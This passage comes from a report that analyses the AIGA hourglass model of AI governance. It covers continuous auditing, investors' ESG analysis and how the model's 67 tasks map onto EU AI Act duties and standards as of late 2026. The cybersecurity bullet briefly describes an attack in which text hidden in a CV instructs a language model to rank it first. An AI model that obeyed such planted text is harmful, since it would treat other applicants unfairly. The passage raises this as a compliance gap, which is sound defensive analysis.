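The main proposal for avoiding an endless chain of systems auditing other systems is to keep audit systems simple and transparent. A program that compares two refusal rates with a threshold is short enough for an auditor to read and test by hand, so it doesn't need another system to audit it. This works for any norm that can be expressed as a calculation. It works less well for a norm such as giving rejected applicants reasons they can understand, because software that judged thousands of letters would probably need another AI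 model.

They also suggest standards and certificates for audit products. A certificate would let customers trust a product without examining it themselves. But the certifier examines one version at one time, so certification has the same weakness as any one-off audit. This matters less if the product is simple and rarely changes.

The remaining suggestion is to adapt the "three lines of defence" that companies use for other risks. Operational managers control risks in their daily work, a risk management function oversees them, and internal auditors check both. Minkkinen and colleagues compare the problem to one that Metcalf and colleagues found in impact assessments, where every justification seems to need another. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that only a forum with legitimate authority to hold somebody to account can end this chain of justifications.

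This is probably the most realistic answer, because it doesn't depend on proving that the software works correctly. It requires separate people for each line, but the 67 tasks give the AI System Owner much of the work of the first two. All three lines are inside the organization, so the public would still have to trust the organization's own account of the result.

Automation may also weaken human control over auditing. Minkkinen and colleagues reply that software can do the mechanical work and leave auditors free for questions that need interpretation. However, employers could use the time saved to employ fewer auditors instead.

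### What research on ethics-based auditing covers

Laine and colleagues examined how researchers on AI auditing define ethical principles and who their work is for. They searched four databases for papers published before March 2022 and found 3,331 records. They screened these down to 110, then added 30 by following up references. Of these 140, they kept the 93 that discussed at least one of the principles or requirements in the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI.

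Justice and fairness are the most common principles in this research, appearing in 84 of the 93 studies. Transparency appears in 53, avoiding harm in 42 and responsibility in 38, though the review's own table differs from these figures by one. Privacy appears in 25 and autonomy in 13, while sustainability, dignity and solidarity appear in none. Laine and colleagues suggest that bias gets so much attention because researchers can measure it and reduce it by technical means, while job losses and autonomous weapons get little.

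Unlike the AI governance studies that Birkstedt and colleagues reviewed, most of these studies are empirical (68 of 93). But 29 of the 68 are design studies, in which researchers build something such as a tool or framework, and doing so reveals little about how audits work in real organizations.

Laine and colleagues also grouped the definitions of fairness, bias, transparency and accountability into 31 entries, which they classified as social or technical and as concerning processes or outcomes. Twenty-two concerned processes, such as how people design a system or explain its decisions. Only two concerned technical outcomes, such as equal error rates for different groups. Technical outcomes are probably the easiest for software to check. One of the two entries covers a family of statistics, so the count understates the work on such measures. Even so, continuous auditing would cover only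 part of what researchers mean by an ethical system, and auditors would have to assess the rest by reading documents and interviewing people.

Even the measurable part can be difficult, because an auditor needs data on people's sex or ethnicity to compare decisions across these groups, and privacy rules may restrict collecting it.

None of the 93 studies was aimed at managers, although the hourglass model depends on their decisions. Developers were the most common audience, with 31 studies, while 23 were for auditors and 16 for regulators. The review has two main limitations. It selected studies using an existing list of principles, so it was unlikely to find principles outside that list, and its search ended before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

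### Investors as auditors

The auditing literature also neglects investors. Many of them already use environmental, social and governance (ESG) analysis, which rates companies on matters such as emissions, human rights and corruption. In *What about investors?*, Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022) asked whether this analysis could also serve as an ethics-based audit of AI. One advantage of ESG analysis over most AI audits is that it covers a whole company instead of a single system.

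The researchers interviewed five senior Finnish experts for 34 to 52 minutes each. Two were chief executives of companies that make AI products, and three worked on responsible investment at a bank, a pension insurer and an asset manager. All five said responsible use of AI was not yet an everyday topic for investors. They knew of no established way to assess it, and expected investors to notice some problems only after a public controversy. They disagreed about whether existing ESG ratings could cover AI. One of the chief executives thought the worst outcome would be for investors to tick a box because a company had published principles, without asking whether anybody applied them.

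From these interviews, Minkkinen and colleagues identified four bottlenecks:

- Investors become aware of problems only after harm has occurred.
- There are no usable measures of responsible AI for a whole organization.
- There are no tools for tracing the effects of AI through supply chains.
- Companies lack guidance on trade-offs, such as the one between privacy and transparency.

In the experience of the five interviewees, ESG analysis could not serve as an audit of AI in 2022. Five interviews in one country can't show how investors in general behave, and investors have surely learned more about AI since then.

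Even with better knowledge, ESG analysts would look for issues that could affect a company's financial performance. A bank that profits from lawful but harmful credit scoring may be in no financial danger, so investors could overlook this harm, which the hourglass tasks also permit.

*Integrating ESG and AI* sets out the kind of assessment framework that the Finnish interviewees lacked. Investors and AI researchers developed it after jointly interviewing 28 companies in eight sectors. They chose companies that were advanced in their use of AI and willing to share information, but investors most need a method that works on companies that are neither.

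### Has continuous auditing become practical?

Organizations can automate record-keeping and some simple checks, but two later proposals for a complete continuous audit have not had a full trial. In 2024 Waltersdorfer and colleagues wrote that the methods were not yet mature and that most AI audits were manual, laborious and one-off. They derived four requirements for better tools from two industrial projects. The tools should help auditors identify the relevant records, collect them from very different kinds of software, automate the collection, and make the results easy to analyse.

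One project involved a federal agency that used machine learning to extract key information from environmental permits. Its auditors wanted to know, for example, how confident the system was on average about each type of information and whether a particular run had succeeded. The other involved a platform where small companies stored their users' health data for research. Auditors there asked whether the system had checked users' consent during data collection and which software libraries analysts had used in a study.

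These examples suggest that software can audit a legal duty if compliance depends only on whether a step took place, as with the consent check. None of them concerns fairness, the subject of most research on ethics-based auditing. Waltersdorfer and colleagues knew of no set of tools that met all four requirements, although existing software for managing machine-learning models covered some of the collection and automation. Their prototype, AuditBox, implemented only part of their design, and they had not yet evaluated the whole.

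In *Keeping AI in Check* (2026), Brackmann reviewed 57 papers and found mostly general recommendations, with no precise procedure for auditing AI continuously. He built a process model for this from existing auditing and IT governance standards, and named it SCARPI after its four phases. An organization defines the scope of the audit, collects and assesses evidence, reflects on the findings and plans improvements, and implements them. It then publishes a statement on the audit's progress, leaving out trade secrets, and starts again.

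SCARPI is continuous in a weaker sense than the Turku group had in mind. The cycle repeats, but much of the evidence comes from interviews and documents, so a fault could go unnoticed until the next round. Unlike the 67 tasks, SCARPI requires a designated body to halt the system or return to an earlier version if auditors find a critical failure, such as unlawful discrimination. A new audit then begins immediately. Brackmann doesn't cite the Turku paper on continuous auditing, whereas Waltersdorfer and colleagues rely on it repeatedly. Brackmann has not yet tested SCARPI in an organization, and names case studies as the next step.

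## What the model offers for compliance with the EU AI Act

Mäntymäki and colleagues wrote the 67 tasks partly to help organizations comply with the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The argument for relying on them now has three steps:

1. The team checked the tasks against the Commission's proposal of 2021.
2. The Act that the EU adopted keeps the relevant duties.
3. An organization that carries out the tasks is therefore well placed to comply.

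Mäntymäki and colleagues compared each element of their framework with the relevant sections of the proposed AI Act. This comparison can show that a task fits the law, but not that the tasks cover all of it. To show that, they would have had to go through the proposal article by article and look for a matching task, which they don't report doing.

The second step mostly holds, because Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, cover the same subjects under the same numbers as in the proposal. But legislators added duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, mentions the largest addition, a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Other additions include a duty for some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI.

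### The Act in December 2026

The Act applies in stages. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the remaining rules on 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start then too, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

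The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as robots that assist in surgery. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of systems listed by use. So nobody can yet observe whether organizations that follow the hourglass model comply more often than others.

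Many existing high-risk systems will also be exempt from the duties at first. A system already in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that launched a credit-scoring system in autumn 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if it kept the design unchanged. The version control tasks (T9 and T14) would help the bank notice a change that ended the exemption, but its lawyers would have to judge which changes are significant.

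The Omnibus also made some duties lighter. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support their learning. Small and medium-sized providers without partner or linked companies can simplify parts of their quality management, an option that only microenterprises had before. Small firms' existing right to simplified technical documentation now extends to somewhat larger companies. The hourglass framework has no reduced version for small firms, so a small provider that carried out all 67 tasks might do more paperwork than the law requires.

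Another amendment helps with the discrimination test in T43. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a bank may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, if the test is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The bank must protect the data, give no other parties access to it and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The limit on access could make such tests difficult for external auditors. Sex, age and native language are not in this specially protected category, so the comparisons in the Finnish credit case would not have needed the permission.

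### Matching the tasks to the articles

In the table below, "close" means that the tasks cover most of a duty. "Partial" means that they leave out something important, and "gap" means that no task deals with the subject, even if a neighbouring task touches on it.

| Provision | Duty | Nearest tasks | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | T40–T48 | Close |
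| Article 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias | T31–T39 | Close |
| Article 11 | Keep technical documentation | T1, and records from many other tasks | Partial |
| Article 12 | Make the system log events automatically | T10 | Gap |
| Article 13 | Give deployers instructions and information | T50 | Partial |
| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | T50 | Gap |
| Article 15 | Make the system accurate and robust | T7, T8, T12, T15 | Partial |
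| Article 15 | Protect the system against attacks | T3, T19 | Gap |
| Article 17 | Run a quality management system | T54–T67 | Partial |
| Article 26 | As deployer, follow the instructions, assign human oversight and monitor the system | T4, T15 | Partial |
| Article 27 | As deployer in some cases, assess effects on fundamental rights | T42 | Partial |
| Article 72 | Monitor the system after its release | T10, T15, T47, T66 | Partial |
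| Article 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | T66 | Gap |
| Chapter V | As provider of a general-purpose model, document it and, for the most capable models, manage systemic risks | T27 | Gap |

The model's tasks on risk and data match the Act best. T44 orders its measures from eliminating harm to managing what remains, which is nearly the order in Article 9. T34 requires data to be "sufficiently relevant, complete, and representative", and Article 10 uses similar words. However, the tasks have an organization judge a system by its own values and risk tolerance, whereas the Act's standard is health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 9 does let the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but an authority can disagree.

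The appendix has no separate task for human oversight, cybersecurity, logging or incident reporting. Each omission would matter in practice:

- **Human oversight.** Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that its users can understand, overrule and stop. T50 gives a rejected loan applicant a way to contest the decision, but that happens afterwards, and only if the applicant complains.
- **Cybersecurity.** An applicant could hide text in a CV that instructs a language model to rank it first. T3 and T19 ask for measures against misuse, which might lead a careful team to consider this, but they don't mention attacks.
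- **Logging.** T10 sets up performance monitoring and the detection of malfunctions. A bank could do both with weekly averages and still be unable to reconstruct how its system treated one applicant in March.
- **Incident reporting.** If monitoring reveals a breach of the law, T66 tells the AI System Owner to correct it. Under Article 73 the provider must also tell the authorities about a serious incident, generally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a credit-scoring system could qualify.

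The team probably missed these four duties because it started from a list of tasks and looked for the matching law, which would not reveal an article that has no task. Later changes to the law don't explain the omissions, because the 2021 proposal already contained all four.

The compliance tasks are the strongest argument that the framework covers the Act. A competent lawyer would find Article 14 while surveying the relevant laws (T60) or assessing compliance before launch (T65), and would find the Act's other requirements the same way, including the formal steps before a high-risk system can go on the market. But the tasks would cover any other law equally well, because the lawyer supplies the content. An organization that used only the other 59 tasks as its checklist for the Act would overlook four duties.

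The gap on general-purpose models matters less for most of the framework's intended users, since Chapter V binds the companies that provide such models. But a bank that builds a credit-scoring system on another company's language model needs information from that company. Under T27, the bank would only review whatever documents are available. Article 25 of the Act, as amended, puts the bank in a stronger position than the framework does, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. An employer that buys a finished CV-ranking tool is a deployer, so it depends mainly on the instructions that Article 13 requires the vendor to supply.

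In other respects the tasks go further than the Act. They apply to every AI system an organization uses, including those outside the high-risk categories, and T40 covers effects on society at large. Article 27 requires a rights assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain financial systems, such as a bank that scores borrowers. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank CVs has no such duty, but the framework would require it to do the assessment in T42 if the likely effects were more than negligible.

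An organization that has done the model's tasks will have a register of its AI systems, people responsible for them, and much of the evidence on risks and data that the Act requires, but it will still need a separate check against the Act. Mäntymäki and colleagues promised little more, since they called their paper an overview and said that organizations would have to work out the details.

### Continuous auditing as post-market monitoring

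Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies. The article doesn't specify which figures to collect or how often. Minkkinen and colleagues proposed in 2022 that continuous auditing could supply these details.

Suppose a vendor sells a CV-ranking tool to 200 employers. The vendor could first turn part of the law into a norm that software can check, such as a maximum difference between the scores of matched applications from men and women. Its software would test each employer's version of the tool every night and report any breach to an auditor outside the product team. The auditor would decide whether the vendor had to correct the tool and whether the breach was serious enough to report under Article 73. The vendor would also have a dated record of the results that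 it could show to an authority.

This is a sensible way to meet part of Article 72. It is especially useful for a tool that retrains on each customer's data, because the vendor can't assume that test results for one version hold for the others. But the vendor would need the employers' cooperation to run it, and the Act gives no figure for an acceptable difference in scores. Software also can't check every requirement that Article 72 refers to. For example, interviews and observation are needed to find out whether recruiters understand the rankings well enough to overrule them.

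The Act requires monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks, but it does not require anything close to real-time checking. A provider whose model never changes could presumably justify a review every few months. Continuous auditing is therefore one possible method, and the case for it depends on how quickly the system or its surroundings change.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties start. It originally had the power to impose a binding template, but the European Union removed that power, partly to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organization. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed. In practice, the monitoring duty should therefore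 start at the same time as the other high-risk duties.

### Standards and legal presumption

A provider that wants legal certainty needs a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Official Journal of the EU lists such a standard, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. AIGA's task list is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not give an organization this presumption of conformity.

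ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI in an organization, is the most obvious alternative to the hourglass model. Both ask an organization to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its practices regularly. An outside body can certify an organization against ISO/IEC 42001, which is a commercial advantage because a customer may accept the certificate as evidence of good management. AIGA offers no certificate, but it is free and sets out the work on each AI system in the order of the system's life cycle. The European Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires.

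The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for organizations that provide AI systems in any sector. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to the Digital Policy Alert database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament reported that month that EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. The others were still in development, and the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

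EN 18286 covers quality management, so a provider that follows it must still find its own way to show, for example, that its data are suitable. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, which are among the subjects that AIGA's tasks omit.

A provider of high-risk systems would now do best to start from EN 18286 and treat the 67 tasks as optional suggestions for daily work. The tasks may be more useful to deployers. EN 18286 is for providers, but a company that only uses AI still has to decide who is responsible for each system and who checks its effects.

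### The DYNAMO study

The most direct outside assessment of the framework's value for compliance is the 2025 study of DYNAMO, the EU-funded cybersecurity project. Burns and colleagues first intended to design their own governance structure, but they found AIGA while looking at potential competitors and decided to ask whether it could guide compliance with the Act and encourage ethical practice. Their work-in-progress paper draws on the Turku group's publications and on official information about the Act.

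Burns and colleagues concluded that the framework aligned well with the Act, reasoning that its developers had paid particular attention to the emerging legislation. But this repeats the first step of the argument without testing it. They describe the eight groups of tasks in general terms and do not match any task to an article of the Act. Doing so would have shown them that the list has no task for cybersecurity, an awkward omission for a cybersecurity project.

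Their legal starting point is also doubtful. They classed DYNAMO as high-risk because it plans to use AI in critical sectors such as energy and healthcare, but classification under the Act depends on a system's purpose, and use in a critical sector is not enough. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components, and the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Some of DYNAMO's tools could be high-risk for other reasons, but the project would have to examine each one.

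The study does show that people outside Turku found the list readable and relevant enough to choose it as general guidance for a real project.

### How much influence the model has had

Researchers outside the project cite the hourglass model, and some have built on it. *From Models to Metrics* (2026), an article by researchers at Columbia University and Monroe University in New York, proposes a framework for companies that use large language models to analyse business data. The researchers consulted 45 practitioners for 15 to 30 minutes each and heard, for example, that companies often decide what counts as success only after a system is running. They present their framework as a complement to the hourglass model, one that keeps the idea of translating principles into practice and adds specific metrics and records, such as evaluation results and plans for handling incidents.

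*From Models to Metrics* describes the hourglass differently from the original by Mäntymäki and colleagues. In its version, the model narrows from principles to a "waist" of standardized processes and controls, such as documentation and review gates, and then widens into the requirements and monitoring of each application. The original never mentions a waist, only sand passing through the middle of the hourglass. Its middle layer contains strategy, values and risk tolerance, and most of the controls are in the bottom layer.

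The new reading may come partly from internet engineering, where the "narrow waist" is the one protocol that all networks share. It is arguably an improvement, because a waist implies a small set of controls that every system must pass, which the original framework lacks. But the article is weak evidence for the 67 tasks, since it adapts only the general image. The practitioners were not testing the hourglass model either, and the researchers describe their own framework as conceptual.

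There is much less evidence of use by organizations. Mäntymäki and colleagues report the trial at one financial company but give no results, and Burns and colleagues report an intention. None of the three papers names an organization that runs its AI according to the tasks. Some organizations may do so without announcing it, because companies seldom publish internal procedures.

Neither the Omnibus nor the Commission's FAQ on standards mentions AIGA or its hourglass model. Legislators rarely credit academic sources, so the model could still have influenced the people who drafted the rules or standards. The similarities between the model's tasks and the Act are not evidence of this, because the documented influence went from the law to the model. The Turku team worked from the Commission's proposal when they wrote the tasks.
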